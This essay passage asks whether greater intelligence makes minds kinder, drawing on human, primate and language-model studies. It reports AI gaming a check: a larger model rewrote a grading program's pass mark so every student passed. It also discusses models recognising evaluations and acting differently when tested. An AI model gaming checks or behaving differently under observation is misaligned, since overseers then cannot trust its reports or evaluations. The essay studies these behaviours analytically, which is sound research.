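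It is less clear whether real models behave like this. When *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed how strongly models internally registered that they were being tested, the effects differed from model to model. But the worry is serious enough that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

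### Twenty-four relatives

The last difficulty is shared ancestry. All humans have the same basic brain plan, and all large language models learn from much the same human text. So if 24 families of language models all became kinder as they grew, that might be closer to one piece of evidence than to 24.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average tells us as much as the average of

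*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 24 families and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.9. A million families would still be worth only 2. Testing more humans runs into the same limit if we want to know about minds in general.

Octopuses are more distant relatives. Their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, before either had much of a brain, but their minds are also products of natural selection. If natural selection shaped knowledge and values together, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues, even distantly related animals may have similar values for reasons that don't apply to a machine.

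So far, the minds most independent of us are too simple to be kind or cruel. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained did not evolve and were not trained on human writing, which makes them more independent of us than an octopus is. However, their standard network had only two hidden layers of 32 units each, and nothing suggests that they understood that another agent could be hurt.

### Weak and strong evidence

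We can put invented numbers on the difference that these confounders make. Let *C* be the general tendency claim and *E* some piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence:

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*E* | *C*)P(*C*) / [P(*E* | *C*)P(*C*) + P(*E* | not *C*)P(not *C*)]

Imagine someone who starts at 20%. She learns that a system trained to be kind behaves more kindly as it grows. If the claim is true, she thinks this had a probability of 0.9. If it is false, she still gives it 0.8, since training alone would probably produce it. Her new probability is

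(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

Suppose instead that she sees the same growth in systems that nobody trained towards kindness. She gives this a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true but only 0.05 if it is false, so she moves to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%

It would take about 21 results of the first sort to have the same effect, and they would have to be independent, which results from similar language models are not. The second experiment could also count against the claim. If the untrained systems didn't become kinder, she would have to lower her probability from 20% to about 10%.

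But the jump to 75% depends on the probability of seeing the growth if the claim is false being only 0.05. If the supposedly untrained systems had read millions of novels and advice columns, they might have learned kindness from them, and that probability might be 0.4. She would then end at 27%, hardly higher than with the weak evidence.

The same caution applies to evidence against the claim. If a system trained to win wars becomes more ruthless as it grows more intelligent, that is only weak evidence, because we would expect the training to have this effect whether or not the claim is true.

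### A cat on the conveyor belt

The most informative test we could realistically run would keep the training goal fixed and vary capability. Researchers might train five versions of an AI, differing only in size, to run a simulated warehouse. All five would train on the same material and be rewarded only for the parcels they deliver. Occasionally, a stray cat falls asleep on the conveyor belt, and stopping the belt delays some parcels. The cat can't repay the AI or complain about it, no rule mentions animals, and as far as the AI can tell, nobody will look at the recordings.

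The researchers should vary how many parcels an agent must give up to make the rescue. A single rescue that requires giving up only a few would not distinguish a considerate agent from the half-hearted one in the cubes example. Finding the number at which each version stops helping would be more useful.

A small version might also run the cat over because it hasn't noticed the animal. To check this, the researchers could train copies of each version to save cats and see whether they can. They should also repeat each situation many times, because a clumsy system does some harm by accident, and fewer accidents could look like more concern. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these two kinds of failure, consistent error and random scatter. On one artificial task, it found that larger models improved mainly by reducing consistent error.

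The second half of the test would hold capability fixed and vary the goal. Some copies would earn rewards for parcels alone, some for parcels and the safety of animals, and some for making a rival warehouse lose parcels. The table gives invented figures for how many parcels each version would give up to save one cat.

| Training goal | Small version | Large version, if intelligence brings kindness | Large version, if only training does |
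|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Parcels and animal safety | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| A rival's losses | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A company that trains its AI to be considerate observes only the case in the middle row, where both hypotheses predict the same thing. Their predictions differ in the other two rows.

Keeping the AI from noticing the test is the hardest part. A clever version may realise that there is no cat, and running over a cat that doesn't exist isn't unkind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls awareness of being tested "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It also describes a possible remedy from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. This worked, but they had created both behaviours themselves,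 so they knew what to look for.

### How close have researchers come?

Nobody seems to have published the whole design, but parts of it have been published. Leibo and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied the size of the network. However, their agents' partners could retaliate or help with the hunt, so the experiment could not distinguish kindness from strategy.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to the second half. It told a model to act as either a generous or a selfish person, kept the rest of the instructions the same, and compared how much money the model gave another player. Using the same model throughout kept capability fixed, but a model can play a selfish person for one task without having selfish final goals.

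Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) come closest to the first half for modern systems in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave AI agents office tasks in which the easy way to reach a target was to break a rule or harm somebody. They then compared a smaller and a larger model from each of two families, running each model 80 times.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the larger model behaved worse than the smaller one in 10 cases and better in 4. One task was to grade students when the school needed 85% of them to pass. The smaller model reported the true pass rate of 71%. The larger one read the grading program, found it could change the pass mark, and tried different marks until everyone passed.

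In Alibaba's Qwen family, the larger model behaved better in 13 cases and worse in 1. Both models were given a patient with fever and severe abdominal pain and a $500 target for tests. The smaller model chose cheap tests totaling $450. The larger model ordered a scan that the patient might urgently need, even though this meant a bad score for cost.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale has no fixed moral direction, and that it can strengthen either the pursuit of targets or the recognition of ethical limits. That seems plausible, but the evidence for the two directions is unequal. If size made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time, but one as uneven as 13 to 1 only about 0.2% of the time. (This treats the cases as independent, though they come in pairs that share a scenario.)

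Li and colleagues also had to assume that the companies trained their smaller and larger models in the same way. If Alibaba gave its larger model more training in good behaviour, that training may explain the improvement, rather than the model's size. Many of the tasks test honesty about records, and a model can do well on those by following a rule, without caring about anyone.

### Beyond the largest version

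If all five warehouse versions passed every check and the larger ones gave up more for the cat, we would know something about minds up to the size of the fifth. We would have to extrapolate far beyond that size to say anything about a superintelligence. A negative result would be limited in the same way, since some kind of concern might appear only in minds that understand others much better than these do.

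The temptations would also be too small. Researchers can offer an AI a thousand parcels in exchange for a cat, but they can't safely offer it control of the world to see whether it declines. They could simulate that choice, but a more capable AI is more likely to notice that the offer isn't real.

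## Are more intelligent humans and animals kinder?

Humans are in one respect easier to study than an AI in a simulated warehouse, because nobody has to convince them that a situation is real. They give money away, cheat each other and care for sick relatives when no researcher is around, and governments keep records of some of this behavior. A few have also faced larger temptations than the AI, because they controlled a whole country.

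### A million Swedes

Elinder and Erixson (2025) compared official Swedish data on the cognitive ability of 1.2 million people with records of who gave to charity, who voted and who had an environmentally friendly car. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), people who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence (15 points on the usual IQ scale) were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own such a car. So if 10 in 100 people of average intelligence gave to charity, about 14 in 100 of those who scored 15 points higher would give.

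The people in these records were not trying to impress an experimenter. Elinder and Erixson also compared twins with each other, which removes differences between families, such as parents' wealth, and the link remained. Most of it also remained after they controlled for several indirect ways intelligence might lead to giving. This is probably the best evidence that more intelligent people are kinder, at least in Sweden.

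Of the three behaviours, giving to charity is the best sign of kindness, because the giver loses money and the person who benefits can rarely repay it. A driver, by contrast, may buy an electric car to save on petrol, and a voter may want lower taxes for herself.

But a gift of the same size may be a smaller sacrifice for a more intelligent person, who can more easily earn the money back. Suppose a gift of 500 kronor raises a stranger's welfare by 10 units, and two people each value a unit of the stranger's welfare at 0.3 units of their own. The gift is then worth 3 units to each of them. If giving up the money lowers one person's welfare by 2 units and the other's by 4, only the first will give, although they care about the stranger equally.

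Wealth seems to matter a little. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. Elinder and Erixson's adjustments make it unlikely that money explains the whole link, but official records don't show how confident a person is that she could always find another job.

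### What people say about themselves

*Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combines 17 samples, totaling 357,568 people, who were asked how compassionate they are and took intelligence tests. It reports a correlation of 0.26 between compassion and general mental ability, after correcting for measurement error.

Correlations run from −1 to 1, and it's hard to tell by looking at one how much it matters. If both traits follow a bell curve and *r* is the correlation between them, the chance that the more intelligent of two random people is also the more compassionate one is

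1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

With a correlation of 0.26 this is 58%. If the traits were unrelated it would be 50%.

Even that modest figure depends on one survey, Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960 and supplied more than 99% of the people. *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, an appendix to Stanek and Ones's book, reports a correlation of −0.01 without it. The remaining 16 samples contain only 3,021 people, but that is enough to make a true correlation of 0.26 in those populations very unlikely.

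Project Talent was huge and representative, so one could argue that it should count for more than the 16 small surveys. But in Project Talent, intelligence also went with good qualities other than compassion. Including it raises the correlation with industriousness from 0.13 to 0.32, and the correlation with sociability from −0.01 to 0.10. A comparison with the full results in *Intelligence-Personality Relations* shows that it also makes intelligent people look much more even-tempered. Perhaps the brightest teenagers in America really were more compassionate, hard-working, sociable and calm than the rest, or perhaps they were just better at seeing which answers would make a good impression.

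The correlation between intelligence and agreeableness as a whole, which includes politeness and modesty as well as compassion, is −0.01 across 375 samples and 329,621 people. This result doesn't depend on Project Talent. *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "agreeableness"?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a barely positive link between IQ and some parts of agreeableness among 493 people.

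Other questionnaires have given contradictory answers. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* describes a study in which people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, said they helped others more. Their ability to take another person's perspective and their concern for that person each explained part of the link. That fits the nurse, who needs both. However, the participants were reporting on their own helpfulness.

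*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports two studies with 1,320 people. Those who did better on verbal, numerical and abstract problems gave less weight to all six moral values they were asked about: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity (GOOD, *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less*).

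This might mean that intelligent people care less about others, or only that they are more reluctant to agree strongly with general statements about morality, since they gave less weight to every value, even ones as different as equality and authority. Someone who only "somewhat agrees" with a statement about compassion may still regularly drive a neighbour to hospital. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* also notes that the data don't show what caused what. Where the questionnaires conflict with the Swedish records, the records deserve more weight because they show what people did with their money.

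### Looking for the evil genius

If intelligence made people ruthless, we'd expect more intelligent people to show more of what psychologists call the "dark triad": psychopathy (callous, impulsive and remorseless behaviour), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation) and narcissism (a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate).

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) tested this "evil genius" hypothesis against its opposite, that less intelligent people resort to manipulation because they can't get ahead in other ways. The review combined 48 samples with 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. The average correlations between the dark traits and intelligence ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, which gives little support to either hypothesis. However, the review excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, who may include many of the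 people with the strongest dark traits.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 143 studies, including some of offenders and patients. Machiavellianism and narcissism were again almost uncorrelated with intelligence. The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.08 across 34,253 people, so more intelligent people were very slightly less psychopathic.

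Even this small effect mostly concerns impulsiveness and crime. Michels found that intelligence was associated with less of the recklessness, thrill-seeking and criminality found in psychopathy, but was unrelated to superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulativeness. A more intelligent person may therefore be less likely to snatch a handbag but no less likely to sell fake cures. Some of the difference in crime might also exist because intelligent criminals get caught less often.

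Michels found a much stronger correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, −0.32, when he pooled the raw scores from seven data sets with 966 people in all. Within most of the separate data sets, it was only about −0.1. Michels suggests that each set contained too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship. The sets may also have differed in other ways, for example if one came from a prison where psychopathy was common and schooling was poor. He puts more trust in the larger meta-analysis, which seems right.

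Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies online, found stronger links among 701 people. IQ had a correlation of −0.24 with sadism, −0.20 with narcissism and −0.02 with Machiavellianism. The sadism result is interesting because sadists want others to suffer, but it comes from one modest sample, and the two meta-analyses found no comparable link for narcissism.

The formula for comparing two random people puts these results on one scale. The last column counts less psychopathy or less sadism as "kinder".

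| Measure | People | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is kinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion, all samples | 357,568 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Compassion, without Project Talent | 3,021 | −0.01 | 50% |
| Psychopathy | 34,253 | −0.08 | 52% |
| Sadism | 701 | −0.24 | 58% |

A less psychopathic person isn't necessarily kinder, since someone can have no dark traits and still never take the time to help anyone. But these studies do count against the folk belief that highly intelligent people are especially likely to be evil. Some are, but dark traits are about as common among people of ordinary intelligence.

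### Clever players and the next round

Groups of intelligent people often do better at the prisoner's dilemma, the game that the two builders played. In 2008 the economist Garrett Jones compared experiments with repeated versions of the game at different American colleges. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* reports that students cooperated 5 to 8% more for every 100 points added to their college's average score on the SAT admissions test. But colleges differ in more than test scores. Students at a selective college may also be richer, or may expect to meet their fellow players again.

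Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted players into groups by intelligence and had each group play among themselves. After every round there was a fixed chance that the game would continue. According to *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, the more intelligent groups cooperated no more than the others at first, but over time they learned better how to return a partner's cooperation. When the chance of another round was lower, intelligence made no significant difference.

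That last result suggests that the extra cooperation was strategic. A selfish player cooperates only if further rounds are likely enough to make it worthwhile, but a player who cares enough about her partner will cooperate however unlikely another round is. With the builders' payoffs of 3 each for cooperating and 5 for a betrayal, a player who values each of her partner's points at *k* of her own will do this if 3 + 3*k* is at least 5, so *k* must be at least two thirds. If intelligence had made the players care that much, the clever groups should have cooperated more in the short games too.

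*Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes two other studies that fit this reading. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues had people play ten rounds and found that a player's own ability didn't predict how much they cooperated, but pairs with a higher average ability cooperated more. More able players were also more likely to return cooperation in the second round. Yamagishi and colleagues found that people whose choices fitted pure self-interest tended to have higher IQs, but these people seemed to behave selfishly only when they expected no consequences.

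The experiments support the argument that intelligence helps people keep up profitable cooperation, but they give little reason to think that it makes people care about their partners. Strategic cooperation is still valuable, because a town where people keep their promises out of self-interest is a much better place to live than one where nobody can think ahead.

### The child who rescues the bird

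In *Solace*, Alan Thompson, a former chair of Mensa's international committee for gifted families, claims a much stronger link at the very top of the human range. He relies on a century of work with children who had extremely high IQs, and cites the psychologist Linda Silverman, who describes gifted children defending classmates from teasing, worrying about world hunger and rescuing injured animals.

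These are good examples of kindness, but plenty of children with ordinary IQs also bring home injured birds. To learn whether gifted children do it more often, someone would have to count the rescues in both groups, preferably without knowing the children's IQs. A parent who thinks of her son as gifted and sensitive will probably remember his kind acts better than his unkind ones.

The largest of the older studies did use a comparison. Beginning in the 1920s, Lewis Terman followed more than 1,500 Californian children whose intelligence put them roughly in the top 1%. According to *Solace*, the average nine-year-old among them scored as high as a typical fourteen-year-old on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability. Terman's character tests gave children chances to cheat and to exaggerate what they knew, which is better than asking them whether they are honest. But a child who finds a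 puzzle easy has less reason to cheat at it, and a child who has read a lot of books has less reason to exaggerate how many.

Terman also found most of the children for his study by asking teachers to name the brightest pupils in their classes. Suppose that half of all very bright children are kind, and that teachers name 80% of the kind ones but only 40% of the others, because a spiteful child makes a worse impression. Two thirds of the children in the study will be kind, even if kindness is unrelated to intelligence. Many of Terman's subjects came from comfortable homes as well, which may help explain the low crime and high civic engagement that *Solace* reports for them as adults.

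In her 1942 book, Leta Hollingworth described twelve children with IQs above 180 as unusually compassionate and truthful, and credited them with acts of moral courage. But the sample was small, and Hollingworth, who had devoted her career to gifted children, judged their character herself.

Miraca Gross gave the Defining Issues Test to exceptionally gifted children in Australia. People taking the test read moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, and choose which considerations matter most. They score higher when they choose general principles over self-interest or obedience to rules. *Solace* lists the scores of two of the children. Jonathon, with an IQ of 170, scored 50, and Fred, with an IQ of 163, scored 48. The averages were 28.7 for high-school students and 44.1 for university students.

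These were impressive scores for children, but the test measures moral reasoning, and the con artist could do well on it too.

The comparison by age also can't show whether gifted people end up kinder; for that, we have to look at adults. A gifted nine-year-old who reasons like a fourteen-year-old has developed early, just as a boy who is very tall at twelve may have had his growth spurt early and end up at an ordinary height. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?*, a study of Mensa members, says that only two of the five main personality traits, openness to experience and neuroticism, have shown consistent links with giftedness, which leaves out agreeableness, the trait that includes compassion.

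Thompson discusses Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician with an IQ of 167 who killed three people with home-made bombs. *Solace* blames his cruelty on a traumatic hospital stay when he was nine months old. The stay may have harmed him, but nobody can check what he would have been like without it. If we assume that trauma spoiled every cruel genius's natural goodness, no cruel genius can count against the claim. And if early trauma can make such a difference, kindness depends on how a mind developed as well as on how intelligent it became.

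### Cats, chickens and Nuremberg

Societies might become kinder as they learn more, even if individuals differ little in kindness. The economist Scott Sumner took roughly this view in a conversation with Nate Soares, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has defended a similar one. Sumner sees a pattern of agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent, and he is cautiously optimistic that it will continue with AI. Peter McCluskey wrote *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* in response to Sumner.

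McCluskey splits this hope into two claims. The first is that cooperative beings with ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world, and he gives this a more than 90% chance. The second is that these beings will cooperate with humans. He is much less sure of this, because two groups can cooperate well with each other while neither cares about a third.

The best historical evidence for the second claim is that people have gradually extended moral concern to outsiders. Many countries abolished slavery, gave women the vote and passed laws against cruelty to animals. We would expect these changes if reasoning about ethics widens our concern, as Singer argues.

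McCluskey's objection is that we measure this progress by our present moral standards. Suppose a drunk man staggers at random around a large square for an hour. Looking back from where he ends up, we'll find that he was on average farthest from that spot at the start and got closer as the hour went on, as if he had been heading there all along. (With *n* equal steps still to go, his average squared distance from the end is *n* times the square of his step length.) In the same way, if moral opinion merely drifted, each generation would look back and see its ancestors slowly approaching the truth.

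This is a good reason not to count every change we approve of as evidence of a trend, but it doesn't mean that abolishing slavery was a passing fashion. The slaves wanted to be free, and we can say that freeing them made them better off without appealing to the moral tastes of our own century. McCluskey mentions that the writer Gwern Branwen disputes how consistent the widening has been. McCluskey adds his own example: parents now give children much less freedom to wander than they did when he was young. He compares this to keeping animals in a zoo, where they are safe but perhaps not happy, and he can easily imagine an AI treating us that way.

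Our treatment of animals is probably the closest human parallel to a superintelligence's treatment of us. McCluskey suggests looking at cats and chickens. Many people spend more on a cat's operation than on their own holiday, yet humans kill tens of billions of chickens a year, most of them raised in crowded sheds. Scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, though better schooling and more practice with abstract puzzles may explain some of the rise. Over much of the same period, farmers were moving chickens from yards into sheds. Extra intelligence evidently didn't prevent this move, and advances in breeding and nutrition made it cheaper to raise chickens this way.

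It seems to McCluskey that greater intelligence hasn't improved how humans treat these animals, but that greater wealth has improved it slightly. He says that most people already know the ethical case against factory farming, and that their behaviour changes mainly because of the price of the alternatives. This fits the calculation about the 500 kronor. A shopper who cares a little about hens will buy the better eggs once the extra cost no longer matters to her, even if she cares no more than before.

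People sometimes answer the optimists by pointing to the Nazis. At the Nuremberg trials of 1945–46, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the leading defendants an intelligence test. Their scores ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published anti-Jewish propaganda, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the court acquitted. Hermann Göring scored 138. Most scored well above the average of 100, yet they had served, and in several cases directed, one of the cruellest governments in history.

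But people who rise to the top of any government tend to be intelligent. To find out whether intelligence made cruelty more or less likely, we'd have to compare the Nuremberg defendants with the leaders of decent governments, or with Germans of similar ambition who refused to take part. The defendants' scores show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee decency in humans, but they're almost no evidence about whether more intelligent people tend to be kinder.

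Organised atrocity requires intelligence, because someone has to draw up the lists, schedule the trains and keep the victims from finding out where they are going. Suppose a more capable society has 5 ruthless people in every 100 instead of 10, but each can do ten times as much harm. The total harm per 100 people rises from 10 units to 50, even though people are kinder on average.

### Marmosets, chimpanzees and voles

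Comparing species covers a much wider range of intelligence than comparing people does. Burkart and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Human Hyper-Cooperation*, gave the same kind of test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. An animal could work a device that brought food within reach of the others in its group but not within its own. The researchers wanted to know whether it would help without being asked and with no immediate benefit to itself.

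The best predictor of helpfulness by far was how much a species shares the care of its infants. Brain size was a poor predictor. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys in which fathers and older siblings carry the babies, were very helpful, and so were humans. Chimpanzees, which have much larger brains than marmosets but mostly leave infants to their mothers, were not. Humans are the most intelligent species in the comparison and among the most helpful, so someone who compared only humans and chimpanzees might easily have attributed our helpfulness to our intelligence.

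Fifteen species is a small sample, and marmosets and tamarins are close relatives, so they don't count as fully separate examples of shared care leading to helpfulness. The test may also underestimate how helpful chimpanzees are, because they compete fiercely over food. In experiments by Felix Warneken and colleagues, chimpanzees handed over objects that a human was struggling to reach, without getting a reward. They may be more willing to help when they can see what someone wants and there's no food to fight over.

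The way primates comfort each other after fights does seem to link kindness with intelligence. The primatologists Frans de Waal and Filippo Aureli found that chimpanzees often put an arm around the loser of a fight or groom him, while macaques, which are less intelligent, hardly ever do. One explanation is that comforting requires an animal to understand that another is upset when it is not upset itself. If so, intelligence makes a kind of compassion possible.

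Comforting others doesn't seem to require high intelligence, since some voles do it. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues reported that prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together, groom a partner that has just been through something stressful. Meadow voles, which live more solitary lives, don't. The two species are closely related and have similar brains, so the difference probably comes from their social lives rather than their intelligence. A chimpanzee that comforts the loser of a fight may better understand what's wrong, but a vole can apparently want to comfort its partner without that understanding.

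### Which of the three claims does this touch?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the conditional tendency claim as it applies to humans. That claim looks partly true. More intelligent people give more, at least in Sweden, and are perhaps slightly less impulsive and less likely to commit crimes, but there is little sign that they are more compassionate by temperament or less manipulative. A tendency this weak would be easy to miss among one's own friends, so people who report that the cleverest person they know is also the kindest are probably noticing something other than this tendency.

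This evidence hardly affects the necessity claim. Göring and Kaczynski would refute it if the threshold for kindness were an IQ of 135, but a believer can set the threshold far above any human's intelligence. The primate evidence doesn't support the general tendency claim, because helpfulness correlated with shared infant care rather than brain size. But it isn't a serious test of that claim either, since all of these animals are our relatives.

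The trend in the human results also can't continue indefinitely. If 10% of people of average intelligence gave to charity, and each extra standard deviation of intelligence multiplied that share by 1.4, the share would pass 100% before seven standard deviations above average. The pattern has to level off or change somewhere, but we can't find out where by studying humans, because none are intelligent enough.

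## Do AI systems become kinder as they become more capable?

Companies release more capable AI systems every few months, so a comparison of kindness and intelligence in AI need not stop at the level of the cleverest human. Researchers can also reset a model after each decision and ask it the same question a hundred times, which they can't do with a person.

In 2025 two research groups compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models are much better at mathematics and programming, but in most of these experiments they treated others worse than ordinary models did. If kindness grew with intelligence, we would expect them to treat others at least as well.

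### Fifteen steps to keeping the money

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) begins with a public goods game. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a shared project. The project doubles what it receives and splits the result equally among all four players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. But a contribution of 100 points returns only 50 to the player who made it, so each player earns more by keeping her points, whatever the others do.

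OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 reasoning steps first, it contributed in 33%. Most of the drop came by five or six steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut the rate by more than half.

They then had four ordinary models and a reasoning counterpart of each play six games 100 times. Three of the games measured cooperation. The table gives the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning model's second.

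| Models | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

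The second figure is lower in all twelve cells, but the results also differ widely between companies. DeepSeek V3 kept its points in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without special reasoning, while Claude cooperated in 96 of 100 when using special reasoning.

In the other three games, players could give up points to punish someone. In one, a player took 30 points from a bystander, and the model could give up 6 points to fine that player 30. GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and o1 in 59. The pattern was less regular in these games, since the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished less in one but more in the other two.

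Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o kept contributing nearly every time, while groups of o1 contributed about 20% of the time. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but the more o1 models a group contained, the less the whole group earned.

### Seven copies of the same player

Human groups often keep free-riders in check by punishing them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do the same. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. The players in a group then put as many tokens as they liked into its common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. In one group, players received 20 more tokens that they could spend on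 rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the victim.

With all seven players in one group, a player who puts a token in the pot gets back only 1.6/7 of a token, or about 0.23. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game five times for most models, but only once for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, because of the expense.

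| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People who played a similar game in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. All the reasoning models are in the lower part of the table. But the three versions of o3-mini differ only in how much they reason, and their average contribution rose with reasoning, from 9.3 to 12.6. The 12.6 comes from a single run, so this isn't strong evidence that reasoning makes models more generous. It still counts somewhat against the claim that reasoning makes them less generous, because this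 is the only comparison in the table that varies reasoning within one model.

Every model had to explain its choices. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff when nobody could punish it. Llama, the most generous model in the experiment, wrote in one explanation that a full contribution would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", and might also earn it rewards from the others. If that explanation is accurate, Llama was cooperating strategically, like the shopkeeper, at least in that round.

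The successful groups also relied on rewards and rarely punished anyone, while the humans punished more often than they rewarded. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a later study, suggests that models may not handle punishment well. It reports that fines did not increase cooperation at any model size tested and that models punished the wrong players, though according to the paper this result still needs replication.

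### Unkind, or good at games?

People don't usually think worse of someone for bankrupting a relative at Monopoly. The models in these experiments were also playing a game, for points they could not spend, and a reasoning model may simply have recognised a textbook problem and given the textbook answer.

Li and Shirado's instructions make this easy to believe. They tell the model that it is taking part in a game and that "preferable strategies" are uncertain, without saying what it should aim for. In one trial, GPT-4o broke the problem into five steps, and the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which nobody had asked it to do. Once it had written that down, even flawless reasoning could lead it to keep the points.

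The same doubt applies to the generous models. In a harmony game, cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that three older non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, cooperated in this game only about 60% of the time. These models often tried to match what the partner had done, without accounting for their own losses from defecting. Three newer reasoning models cooperated every time. If GPT-4o sometimes defects when cooperation benefits every player, including itself, we can't be sure that it contributes to a common pot out of concern for the others.

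Some models also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve models through several social games and varied details that don't affect the rules. Swapping the order in which the instructions listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Only 8 of 71 such changes made a clear difference, but a kind person doesn't become selfish because the options are listed in a different order. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperates 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80, while Gemma-3-12B cooperates 100% of the time in both cases.

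All four reasoning models gave away less in the dictator game, a result that is harder to explain away because the game involves no partner to outwit. R1, the least generous, still gave 28%, the human average that Bin Tareaf uses as a benchmark. But the humans, unlike the models, were giving away something they could have used.

On balance, the 2025 results look more like a different reading of the task than a loss of kindness, because there is little sign that the ordinary models were kind to begin with. This isn't entirely reassuring, since a system that treats a common pot as a puzzle about its own payoff might treat a negotiation with a real pensioner the same way.

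### The last round again

No one seems to have repeated either experiment exactly with the most recent models. In the closest study, De Melo and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 on 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with ten runs in each of 18 conditions. The three models cooperated in 57%, 52% and 54% of rounds, respectively. Among the older models, the rates ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5. So the newer models, all of which are reasoning models, were not less cooperative overall.

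However, they were more selective about whom they cooperated with, cooperating in 91% of rounds with a partner programmed to be generous and 18% with one programmed to exploit them. A kind player and a shrewd one could both behave this way, so we can't tell from these results which they were.

The last round is more informative because nobody can retaliate afterwards. With a generous partner, Claude always cooperated in the last round, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. With the payoffs in this game, as with the builders', a player who expects the partner to cooperate in the last round should cooperate too only if it values the partner's points at least two thirds as much as its own. Claude's choices fit a player who cares that much, but they also fit one who has learned the rule "repay good with good" and applies it without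 caring about anyone.

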